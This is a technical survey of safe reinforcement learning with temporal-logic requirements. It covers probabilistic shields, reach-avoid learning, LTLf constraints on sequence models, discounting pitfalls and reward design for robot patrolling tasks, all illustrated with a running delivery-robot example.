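*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for MDPs with uncertain outcomes. In a common version, the shield calculates the probability of a violation if the robot takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold set by the designer.

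*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields of this kind and connects them to standard reinforcement learning software. The user has to supply a model of the environment, including the probabilities, in a special modelling language. For a collection of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the library generates the model automatically. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. If all the actions in a state exceed the risk threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. Because the library lists every state individually, it can handle only small state spaces.

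Pranger and Könighofer tested the library in two grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the robot had a 10% chance of slipping on tiles near lava. Robots with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded robot learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of being caught. The shielded robot soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary.

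A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. With a threshold of 10%, the delivery robot may drive past the stairs because this carries a risk of exactly 10%. On the way back it may pass them again for the same reason, which brings the total risk to 19%. After ten passes the total is 65%. TempestPy's shields do not track earlier risks, so they also do not limit the total risk when the threshold is above zero.

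In a power-management task from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), a reward-seeking policy without a shield failed with probability 47.9%. Adding a standard probabilistic shield did not reduce this risk, because the shield allowed every action whether the acceptable risk was set to 1%, 5% or 20%.

They also prove that once the designer accepts some risk, no shield can have both properties of the original shield. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the acceptable risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield can detect which action the robot is about to take in the room it is in, but not which action it would have taken in the other. If the shield allows the fatal action in both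 rooms, it is unsafe. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only in that room, which is within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually many, and the designer has to choose between them. In the example, one shield allows the fatal action only in the first room and another only in the second. To approach such a shield, their method starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through choices that the policy has made or tried to make, together with the history leading up to each, and permits each choice if the worst-case risk of the whole run stays within the limit. It can use existing logs or collect choices while the robot is running. If it collects them during a run, it must wait until the run ends before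 changing the shield, because changes during a run can break the guarantee.

The method guarantees the risk limit for the whole run, provided the designer knows all the transition probabilities. In the largest test, a drone delivery task with about 87,000 states, a reward-seeking policy failed 91% of the time without a shield. The original kind of shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 16% of the policy's choices. With an acceptable risk of 20%, the shield built during operation allowed 73% of the choices, and the drone failed in 19.7% of simulated runs. Lowering the acceptable risk to 5% reduced the allowed choices to 25%.

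### Estimating the probabilities

The designer often knows that the floor is slippery but not how slippery. If the designer measures the slip rate and treats the result as exact, an estimate that is too low would make the shield too permissive. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an interval for each probability and assume the worst value within it.

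For example, if the robot slides 10 times in 100 simulated trials, a 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. A designer who accepts a 15% risk of falling would get a shield that blocks the north lane. With 100 slides in 1,000 trials the interval shrinks to between 8.2% and 12.0%, and the shield can allow one pass. (The actual method needs somewhat wider intervals, because all of them have to be correct at once.)

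The shield also keeps a risk budget. Before each action, the learner must reserve an amount of risk for each possible next state. The average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current budget. This avoids the difficulty with the two rooms. A learner that plans to take the fatal action only in the first room reserves a risk of 100% for that room and 0% for the other, which averages 50%. The shields that Heck and colleagues study have no access to such plans.

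The method needs a simulator in which it can try every action in every state, or at least in every state of a finite model that covers what matters for safety. It also needs either a list of the possible transitions or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without this information, a slide might still be possible however many trials passed without one. If these requirements are met, then with a confidence chosen beforehand (95% in the experiments), every policy that the shield permits keeps the risk of violation within the limit, both during training and afterwards. Under some further conditions, the loss of reward compared with the best safe policy is also small, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

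Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a shield because the intervals were too wide. Whenever they could, the learner met the required safety level, and its rewards approached those under a fully known model as the number of samples increased. Learners with shields based on simple estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes from each of three training runs, too few to measure a small risk accurately, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof.

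Without a simulator, the robot has to collect the data itself. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The learner starts with a very cautious shield, and the software recalculates it every 1,000 episodes from the transitions observed so far. A cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, so the robot would never find out which unfamiliar actions are safe. The researchers therefore let the robot explore by ignoring the shield in 5% of steps and picking any action at random, which means that safety is not guaranteed during training.

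Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In most of the five environments, agents trained with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents trained with a shield that used the true probabilities. In one task, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with the true-probability shield. However, the adaptive shield's policy earned less than half the reward of the true-probability shield's policy. In an aircraft task, the final shielded policy was still unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, partly because the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

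These shields look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that number can greatly affect safety. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and failed 40.1% of the time. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the final policy never failed.

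### Learning a way back to safety

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies side by side. One pursues the reward, and a backup policy tries only to avoid a violation. The shield allows the first policy's action if the backup policy could take over afterwards and the risk of a violation would be low enough. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. The risks allowed at each step must add up to no more than the risk limit for the whole run.

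How the designer divides this risk among the steps affects which actions the robot can take. If the delivery robot has a limit of 15% for a run of 20 steps, equal shares allow 0.75% per step. The robot could then never pass the stairs, although a single pass is within the limit for the run. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares too cautious for this reason and suggest keeping one budget for the run, subtracting only the risk the robot takes at each step.

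RECREG comes in three versions, which differ in how they estimate the risk of an action:

- If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the software can calculate the risk exactly, and the limit holds from the start of training.
- If not, the software can estimate the probabilities from the robot's experience. The guarantee then holds with high probability once the robot has tried every action in every state often enough.
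- The third version learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

All three assume that the risk of an unsafe action appears within a fixed number of steps and that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state.

The sufficient number of visits grows with (H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ), where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For a corridor with 17 cells and five actions, with H = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 500 million visits, ignoring a constant factor, for each action in each cell, including the action of driving into the slippery cell.

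In practice, RECREG learned from far less data. In a set of small environments, it reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. The methods it was compared with were less reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version of RECREG with known probabilities to ProbShield, an earlier method that divides its risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety level on one task, RECREG with 95.1% instead of 96% and ProbShield with 98.5% instead of 99%. Both shortfalls are within measurement error.

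## Reach the goal and avoid hazards on the way

Under a reach-avoid requirement, the robot must reach the goal and stay out of the hazard on the way. For the delivery robot, whose hazard is the stairs, this is (¬hazard) U goal, or G ¬hazard ∧ F goal if it must also keep off the stairs after the delivery. A shield for G ¬hazard alone is not enough, because the robot could stay at its charger forever without violating it.

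Many jobs have several goals in a fixed order, and the hazards can change from one stage to the next. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a learning method, ACQL, for such jobs.

### The current goal and the current hazards

Suppose people are meeting in the room with the call button. The robot has to stay out of the room until it has delivered its parcel, then go there, and keep off the stairs throughout:

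G ¬hazard ∧ ((¬answer) U goal) ∧ F answer

Software translates this into an automaton with three stages and a violation state. At each stage, ACQL gets the current safety condition by negating the transitions into the violation state, which describe what the robot must avoid. It gets the current goal from the other transitions out of the stage, which describe what would complete that stage.

| Stage | Current goal | Current safety condition |
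|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | Desk | ¬hazard ∧ ¬answer |
| After the delivery | Room | ¬hazard |
| Finished | Room | ¬hazard |

The room turns from a hazard into the goal as soon as the robot delivers. In the finished stage, ACQL keeps the last goal, so the robot learns to stay near it.

The designer has to say which propositions stand for places to reach. Each proposition also needs a measurement, as in signal temporal logic (STL), that is positive when the proposition is true and negative when false. For ¬hazard this could be the distance to the edge of the stairwell. The method handles any formula that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise, and this covers every robot mission pattern in the catalogue.

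### Two values instead of one reward

ACQL learns in the product, with the current goal added to the state, and trains two neural networks. The first estimates the discounted reward that follows each action. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends near the last goal once the automaton accepts, and nothing before that, so it rarely gets a reward early in training. ACQL therefore uses an existing technique, hindsight experience replay, which relabels a run as if the place where it ended had been the goal. If the robot stops two cells short of the desk, it still learns how to reach the cell where it stopped.

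The second network estimates safety by predicting the lowest value the current safety measurement will take from now on, averaged over possible runs. The robot considers only actions whose predicted value is above a limit, normally zero, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If no action passes, the robot takes the safest one.

With a single mixed reward, enough progress towards the goal can outweigh any fixed penalty. ACQL uses the reward only to rank actions that have already passed the safety test, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size. Predicting a minimum is also easier than predicting a total, because the minimum depends only on the worst moment. To predict the total penalty for future violations, the network would have to learn how many there will be and when they will happen.

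Unlike a shield, ACQL needs no model of the environment, but it has to learn from experience what is unsafe. In one training step out of ten, it picks a random action without using either network. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge to the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also requires a discount factor in the safety estimate to approach 1. The experiments used neural networks and raised this factor only to 0.98, so the proof does not cover them.

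Because the safety estimate is an average, it can also be positive for a risky action. Suppose the measurement is +1 on the corridor floor and −1 in the stairwell. Driving past the stairs then has a predicted minimum of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. This is above zero, so ACQL would allow it. With these measurements, a limit of zero permits any risk below 50%. To keep the robot out of the north lane, the designer would have to raise the limit to 0.8, and would need to know the slip rate to choose that number.

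### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on three simulated robots: a point moving in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The arenas had no physical obstacles, so the robots could learn about forbidden regions only from the formula. They compared ACQL with two other methods. The Logical Options Framework learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other method, a reward machine with extra rewards for progress, ends a run when the robot breaks a safety condition.

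Each method trained for five million steps, except the Logical Options Framework, which trained for five million steps per goal. The table gives the percentage of successful test runs for the point, the quadcopter and the ant, in that order. The letters g₁ and g₂ stand for goals and o for a forbidden region.

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (g₁ ∧ X F g₂) | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
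| F g₁ ∧ F g₂ | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| F g₁ ∧ G ¬o | 100 / 95.0 / 85.0 | 0 / 15.0 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| (¬o) U (g₁ ∧ X F g₂) | 60.0 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
| G F (g₁ ∧ X F g₂) ∧ G ¬o | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The last task is endless, so a run counted as a success if the robot completed at least one loop and never entered the forbidden region.

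The Logical Options Framework does about as well as ACQL on tasks without a forbidden region, but it almost always fails on tasks with one, despite the large penalty. This is good evidence for treating safety separately, at least against these two competitors. In a further test that supports the same conclusion, replacing the predicted minimum with a discounted sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with forbidden regions from 75.4% to 4.6%. Hindsight replay mattered about as much. Without it, success across the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

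The paper doesn't count violations separately. A failed run may have entered the forbidden region or never reached the goal, so we can't tell from these figures how often ACQL is unsafe. ACQL's results also vary between training runs. For the point robot on the fourth task, the reported average and spread are only possible if three of the five trained policies succeeded every time and the other two never did.

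The researchers also trained a policy for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. The arm had to visit three positions in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the paper does not say how many times the physical arm did the task. The result therefore shows that a policy can transfer from simulation to the real arm, but not how reliably.

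### Requirements for runs that end

These formulas describe infinite traces, but each test run stopped after 1,000 steps. Most reinforcement learning also runs in episodes that end and restart. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) has the same operators as LTL, but G, F and U apply only up to the last moment of the trace. X φ is false at that moment because there is no next one. With a second operator, "weak next", the formula is true there.

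Every requirement is either satisfied or violated by the end of the episode. A robot that has not reached the desk by then has violated F goal, and one that has not fallen has satisfied G ¬hazard. An ordinary finite automaton is therefore enough to check the requirements, which are satisfied if it is in an accepting state when the episode ends. In that case, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the expected reward is then exactly the satisfaction probability.

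On a finite trace, the robot must satisfy F goal before the episode ends, so the episode's length becomes part of the requirement. Some formulas also change meaning. On an endless trace, G F goal requires the robot to keep returning to the desk, which is what patrolling needs. On a finite trace, it only requires the robot to be at the desk at the last moment, when there is no later chance to get there.

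### Adding formulas to sequence models

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses LTLf where the robot can't learn by trial and error, so its policy learns from a fixed collection of past runs. The policies are transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. They treat a run as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and predict the next item. They learn to imitate and extend the recorded runs, including the unsafe ones.

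To make the model respect a formula, the researchers add a second term to its training objective. The model generates complete runs of its own, and a version of the automaton that works with probabilities calculates the chance P that these runs satisfy the formula. Training then minimises

α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · (prediction error),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the formula. A run without an end marker counts as a violation, even of a pure safety formula.

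They tested two formulas in a grid world with bombs and coloured goal cells: G ¬bomb alone, and G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. Reaching a goal or a bomb ends the episode. The first model was a Decision Transformer, which chooses actions to match a desired total reward. The results were almost the same for both formulas:

| Weight α | Hits a bomb | Reaches a goal | G ¬bomb | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
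| 0 to 0.4 | Always | Never | Violated | Violated |
| 0.6 | Never | Never | Satisfied | Violated |
| 0.8 | Never | Always | Satisfied | Satisfied |

At a weight of 0.6, the policy trained on G ¬bomb satisfies its formula perfectly but, like the idle delivery robot, doesn't reach a goal. Adding F goal makes this behavior a violation, but the policy trained on the longer formula at the same weight doesn't reach a goal either. At 0.8 both policies succeed, including the one whose formula doesn't include F goal. That policy may have learned to reach the goal from the recorded runs.

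The second model, a Trajectory Transformer, also predicts future states, and it improved much less. With G ¬bomb at a weight of 0.8, the share of safe runs rose from 35.3% to 49.9%. With the longer formula, the best weight was 0.1, and the model satisfied the requirement in 4.7% of runs, up from 1.8%, but still hit a bomb in 65.0%. The method can impose formulas that an ordinary safety shield cannot, and it needs no model of the environment beyond the recorded runs, but it gives no guarantee. The right weight also differs between models and formulas, so the designer again has to tune a number.

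### How discounting distorts "eventually"

Discounting already made the delivery robot prefer the risky north lane at γ = 0.9. With a longer detour, even 0.99 is too low. If a run that reaches the goal at step k scores γᵏ, two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Chance of success | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 60 steps | 100% | 0.55 | 0.94 |

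With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice and the one used in the ACQL experiments, the learner chooses the route that fails one time in ten. The safe route has the higher value only if γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.998. In the delivery robot's corridor, the detour was only two steps long, so a γ of 0.949 was enough to make the safe route the better choice.

The discount factor must be close to 1, but how close depends on probabilities that the learner does not know, so no single value works in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy, or even a nearly best one.

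Adalat and colleagues give a bound for episodes of at most H steps. Choosing γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted score within ξ of the satisfaction probability for every policy, so the policy with the best score falls short of the best possible probability by at most ξ. For ξ = 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9991 for episodes of up to 60 steps and 0.99995 for the 1,000-step episodes in the ACQL experiments. Adalat and colleagues also note that the problem disappears if every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, because discounting then reduces the reward for every success by the same factor.

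The obvious remedy is to set γ to 1, which is safe when episodes must end. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail when they need not end. For example, a robot one step from the desk can either wait or go. If it waits, it can still reach the desk later, so both actions have the value 1. A policy that picks any action with the highest value may wait every time and never arrive, even though the value it computed for F goal is correct. The paper's remedy is a countdown timer. The robot finds the shortest deadline by which it can still achieve the best possible result and acts to meet it. The paper proves that this works when each action has a single known outcome. The same values can also be used to correct another policy's actions, as a shield does. On a small drone, a filter for safety alone kept the drone safe but let it violate the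 rest of its requirement, while a filter for the whole formula made it satisfy both.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, discount only the steps on which the automaton is in an accepting state, so taking longer to reach one does not reduce the return. They designed this mainly for endless tasks, and prove that the resulting policy's satisfaction probability is within 2 log(1/γ) · O of the best possible, where O is the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy makes in runs that fail. For "no hazard until goal", O is zero because the automaton accepts only after a safe arrival, so the policy with the highest return also maximises the satisfaction probability for any γ below 1. But waiting outside the desk does not reduce the return, so a learner still needs some way to break ties in favour of moving.

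Another approach, from *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the ordinary discount and corrects for it afterwards by dividing the discounted score by the average of γᵏ over successful runs. In the example at γ = 0.99, this turns 0.81 back into 0.9 and 0.55 back into 1. The uncorrected score is a proven lower bound on the chance of success, but the corrected score is only an estimate because the learner has to calculate the average from the runs it has seen.

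Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm uses no rewards. It estimates the transition probabilities from simulated runs and directly calculates the best policy for reaching the goal. It works in stages, and each stage uses more runs and allows a smaller error than the last. With probability 1, it outputs only optimal policies from some stage onwards, but one cannot tell from the output when it has reached that stage.

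*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds the preference for speed into the requirement. It uses a logic in which a trace scores higher the sooner it satisfies the formula, and a late failure scores higher than an early one. This makes learning easier but changes the meaning of "eventually". The logic suits designers who would accept a risk of failure to finish sooner, for example a 10% risk to save 50 steps.

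### When reaching and avoiding conflict

If cleaners close the south lane, the delivery robot can reach the desk only by driving past the stairs, so no policy is certain to satisfy G ¬hazard ∧ F goal. The best policy then satisfies it with 90% probability, and the three usual ways of imposing the requirement lead to different behaviour.

With a weighted reward, the robot's behaviour depends on the size of the penalty. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and a penalty of c for a fall, then without discounting, driving past the stairs has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1c. The robot goes if c is below 9 and stays at the charger forever if c is above 9. This threshold depends on the slip rate, as does the penalty needed to send the robot round by the south lane.

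A hard constraint on falling always keeps the robot at its charger, and in some states no policy can satisfy it. A robot already sliding towards the stairs may have no safe action left, so a method that accepts only safe policies cannot select any. In such a state, ACQL takes the safest available action. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) draws the same distinction across the whole state space. The robot pursues reward where it can stay safe and tries to recover elsewhere.

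Pan and colleagues set a probability threshold p for the whole reach-avoid requirement. If any policies can meet it, the robot should choose the one with the lowest cost. With both lanes open, the delivery robot would take the north lane, which uses less battery, at a threshold of 85% and the south lane at 95%. Pan and colleagues argue that a weighted sum or a cost budget can't express this aim directly, because the designer would have to find the right weight or budget by trial and error.

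A simulated hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions hardly moved when the success threshold was zero. Thresholds from 10% to 70% gave high success rates at moderate cost, while thresholds of 80% or more raised the cost sharply for little extra success. The threshold influenced the balance between cost and success but did not set the success rate exactly. At a threshold of 50%, the robot reached its goal safely in about 94% of runs, because the training method searches for changes that both reduce cost and increase success.

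If no policy can meet the threshold, their objective is to maximize the probability of success. With the south lane closed and a threshold of 95%, the delivery robot would therefore drive past the stairs, which has a 90% chance of success, rather than wait at the charger, which has none. A shield that limits the risk of falling to 5% would instead keep the robot at the charger. The 95% threshold counts a missed delivery and a fall equally as failures, so a designer who considers a fall worse needs a separate limit on the risk of falling.

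## Visit places again and again: patrolling with a learned policy

A delivery is over once the robot reaches the desk, but a patrol has no last step. If the delivery robot must go back and forth between its charger and the desk for ever without falling, the requirement is

G F goal ∧ G F charger ∧ G ¬hazard.

If a robot patrols forever, even a small risk that it keeps repeating will eventually cause a failure. Each time it takes the north lane, it passes the stairs and has a 0.9 chance of not falling, so its chance of never falling is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × …, which is zero. If it takes the south lane, it satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

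### Eight rooms and a corridor

Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a simulated robot on a patrol of this kind. The building has eight rooms and one corridor. The robot has to keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor, in any order, and must never enter four others. If a and b stand for entering the two target rooms, A and B, and c for entering a forbidden room, the requirement is

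G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c.

In the corridor, the robot picks a room and reaches it nine times in ten; otherwise it stays where it is. Inside a room, it picks a direction, and one time in ten it moves the opposite way. The learner is not given these probabilities.

If the policy depends only on where the robot is, it has a single action for the corridor, such as "go to A". The robot enters A, returns to the corridor and goes to A again, so it never enters B. Any other fixed action fails in the same way. As on the delivery robot's round trip, tossing a coin would work but waste many moves, so the robot needs a memory, in this case of which room it has already visited.

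### From the formula to the reward

A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run that passes through its accepting states infinitely often. Oura and colleagues use a generalised version that marks transitions instead of states and has several accepting sets. The run must take transitions from every set infinitely often.

For the room task, this automaton has only two states, "safe so far" and "violated". In "safe so far", reading a takes a transition from the first accepting set and reading b takes one from the second, and both return to "safe so far". Reading c leads to "violated", which the automaton never leaves.

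The automaton accepts exactly the right runs, but it is no use as a memory. As long as the robot stays out of the forbidden rooms, the automaton never changes state, so the product tells the policy nothing beyond the robot's location. Oura and colleagues therefore add one bit for each accepting set, which records whether the run has used that set in the current round. Once the run has used every set, all the bits return to zero and a new round begins:

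| Visited in this round | Enters A | Enters B | Enters a forbidden room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Reward; now "A only" | Reward; now "B only" | Violated |
| A only | No reward; no change | Reward; now "neither" | Violated |
| B only | Reward; now "neither" | No reward; no change | Violated |

The product pairs each of the nine locations with each of the three safe rows, which gives 27 safe states. The corridor appears in three of these states, so the policy can choose a different action there in each one. The learner receives a reward of 2 whenever the robot enters a target room not yet visited in the current round, and nothing otherwise.

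The usual way to turn a generalised automaton into an ordinary one is to fix the order. The automaton waits for a, then for b, and only the second step is accepting. This needs two safe states instead of three, but it gives a reward once per round instead of twice, and a visit to B before A doesn't count. The difference in size grows with the number of places. For ten places, the bits need 1,023 combinations, whereas a fixed order needs ten states.

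Oura and colleagues compared the two versions using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, in 100 training sessions of 1,000 episodes each. Both versions found an optimal policy that satisfied the formula, but the version with the bits found one faster. They also tested a reward that Hasanbeig and colleagues had proposed in 2018 and 2019. This method also records which accepting sets are still to be visited, but it uses the record only to calculate rewards, not as an input to the policy. With the two-state automaton, the resulting policy always took the same action in the corridor and failed to satisfy the formula.

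### Automata that guess

A deterministic Büchi automaton can express any patrol, but not a persistence property such as F G charger, "eventually stay at the charger forever". Learning methods that aim to cover all of LTL mostly use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. The automaton can jump from the first part to the second without reading any input, but it can never go back. All the accepting states are in the second part, where the current state and the propositions determine every move.

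For F G charger, the first part is a single state, "not settled". The jump leads to "settled", which is accepting, and the run fails if the robot is ever away from its charger after that. In the product, the jump is an extra action that the learner can take when it predicts that the robot will stay at its charger from then on. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that if the prediction is wrong and the run fails, the learner can still make the right one in a later episode.

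In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain that a general nondeterministic Büchi automaton can be unsuitable because its choices may depend on future events, which the robot cannot know. Suitably constructed limit-deterministic automata avoid this problem.

### When the reward matches the requirement

Oura and colleagues prove that if some policy has a positive probability of satisfying the formula, then for any discount factor close enough to 1, the policy with the highest reward does too. They do not prove that this policy's probability is the highest possible, leaving that to future work.

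An ordinary discounted reward depends on how often the robot makes an accepting transition, while the requirement is only that it never stop making them. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making them at every step and otherwise makes none. The first policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. But if each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, then for γ close to 1 the first policy has an expected return of about 0.1/(1 − γ) and the second 0.5/(1 − γ). The learner therefore chooses the second policy, and moving γ closer to 1 does not change this.

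Hahn and colleagues solve this by turning the endless task into one of reaching a target. After each accepting transition, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ, and if it does, the learner receives a reward of 1. A run that would make n accepting transitions has a probability of 1 − ζⁿ of earning the reward. As ζ approaches 1, this probability approaches 0 for any run with finitely many accepting transitions, but it stays at 1 for a run with infinitely many. The expected reward therefore approaches the satisfaction probability.

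The drawback is that the reward arrives late. With ζ = 0.99, the robot makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that this delay requires long training episodes, and they propose a version that gives rewards earlier.

Bozkurt and colleagues pay a little at every accepting state and use two discount factors:

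- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1.

If γ were exactly 1, a run with n visits to accepting states would score

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bⁿ,

the same expression as before with γ_B in place of ζ. But with γ at 1, Q-learning can get stuck. If it starts with an estimate of 1 for every action, for instance, nothing it experiences will lower the estimates. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore keep γ below 1 and let both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B. They prove that the value of every policy then approaches its satisfaction probability. They also prove that for any γ above some threshold below 1, the policy with the highest value maximises the satisfaction probability.

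Their experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. Suppose the delivery robot reaches an accepting state at the end of each round trip. At that moment, the value of patrolling through the south lane is 0.985 and the value of patrolling through the north lane is 0.05, close to the true probabilities of 1 and 0.

The result holds for any LTL formula and any MDP with finitely many states, and learning requires no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities or of which transitions are possible. But the threshold for γ depends on both, so the designer cannot tell beforehand whether a given value is high enough.

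In one experiment, a robot in a nursery has to check on a baby again and again, returning to its charger in between, and must stay out of a danger zone. When it tries to leave the baby, one time in ten it bumps into the wall and wakes the baby, and then it has to notify an adult before going on. The formula also forbids the robot from disturbing the adult for no reason, and from going back to the baby before visiting either the adult or the charger. The automaton has 47 states and the grid has 20 cells, so the product has 940 states. After 100,000 episodes of Q-learning, the robot took different routes from the same cells depending on whether it was coming from the charger, leaving a sleeping baby or leaving one it had woken.

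### Why rewards from Rabin automata can fail

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt to derive such rewards, in 2014, using a deterministic Rabin automaton, which can also express every LTL formula. This automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each with a "bad" set and a "good" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses the bad set only finitely often and the good set infinitely often. The learner works with one pair at a time and receives a negative reward for bad transitions and a positive reward for good ones.

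Hahn and colleagues found that this method can miss the best policies and underestimate the satisfaction probability. This can happen when there are several pairs. Suppose the delivery robot must eventually settle for ever at either the charger or the desk, and the automaton has one pair for each place. At the start of each run, a fire door closes and traps the robot on the charger's side or the desk's side with equal probability. The robot can always satisfy the requirement by settling at whichever place it can reach. But a learner that uses the charger's pair receives no reward on the desk's side, so it has no incentive to settle there and estimates the satisfaction probability at 50%.

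According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the method can also fail if the robot could stay for ever in some part of the product without satisfying the formula. They say that the first reward based on a limit-deterministic automaton, which Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed in 2018, has a similar weakness. So the discounting had to change as well as the automaton. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes turning the Rabin condition into a suitable reward as difficult, if not impossible.

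### When the reward hardly ever comes

A correct reward is of little use if the robot never receives it. A robot that must visit three places while avoiding a fourth before it first receives the reward may explore at random for a very long time and learn nothing. If it can earn some other reward in the meantime, it may learn to collect only that one.

One answer is to replay each real step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states, as methods based on reward machines do. If the robot reaches the last place on its round without having visited the others, it can still learn what reward that step would have brought at the end of a round. Voloshin and colleagues combine this replay with eventual discounting. But the robot still has to reach that last place by chance, and then learn the rest of the round backwards from there.

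Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, reward partial progress instead. Their method, CyclER, first lists the automaton's paths from the start to an accepting state and its cycles from one accepting state to the next, leaving out any that contain an unnecessary loop. After each episode, it checks how far the robot got along each one and bases the reward on whichever gives the highest total. Each transition in a path of k transitions gives a reward of 1/k, and no transition is rewarded twice before the next visit to an accepting state, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the first step.

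In their example, a robot has to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. Suppose it visits red and then green before the episode ends:

| Path to the accepting state | Reward for this episode |
|---|---|
| All three at once | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
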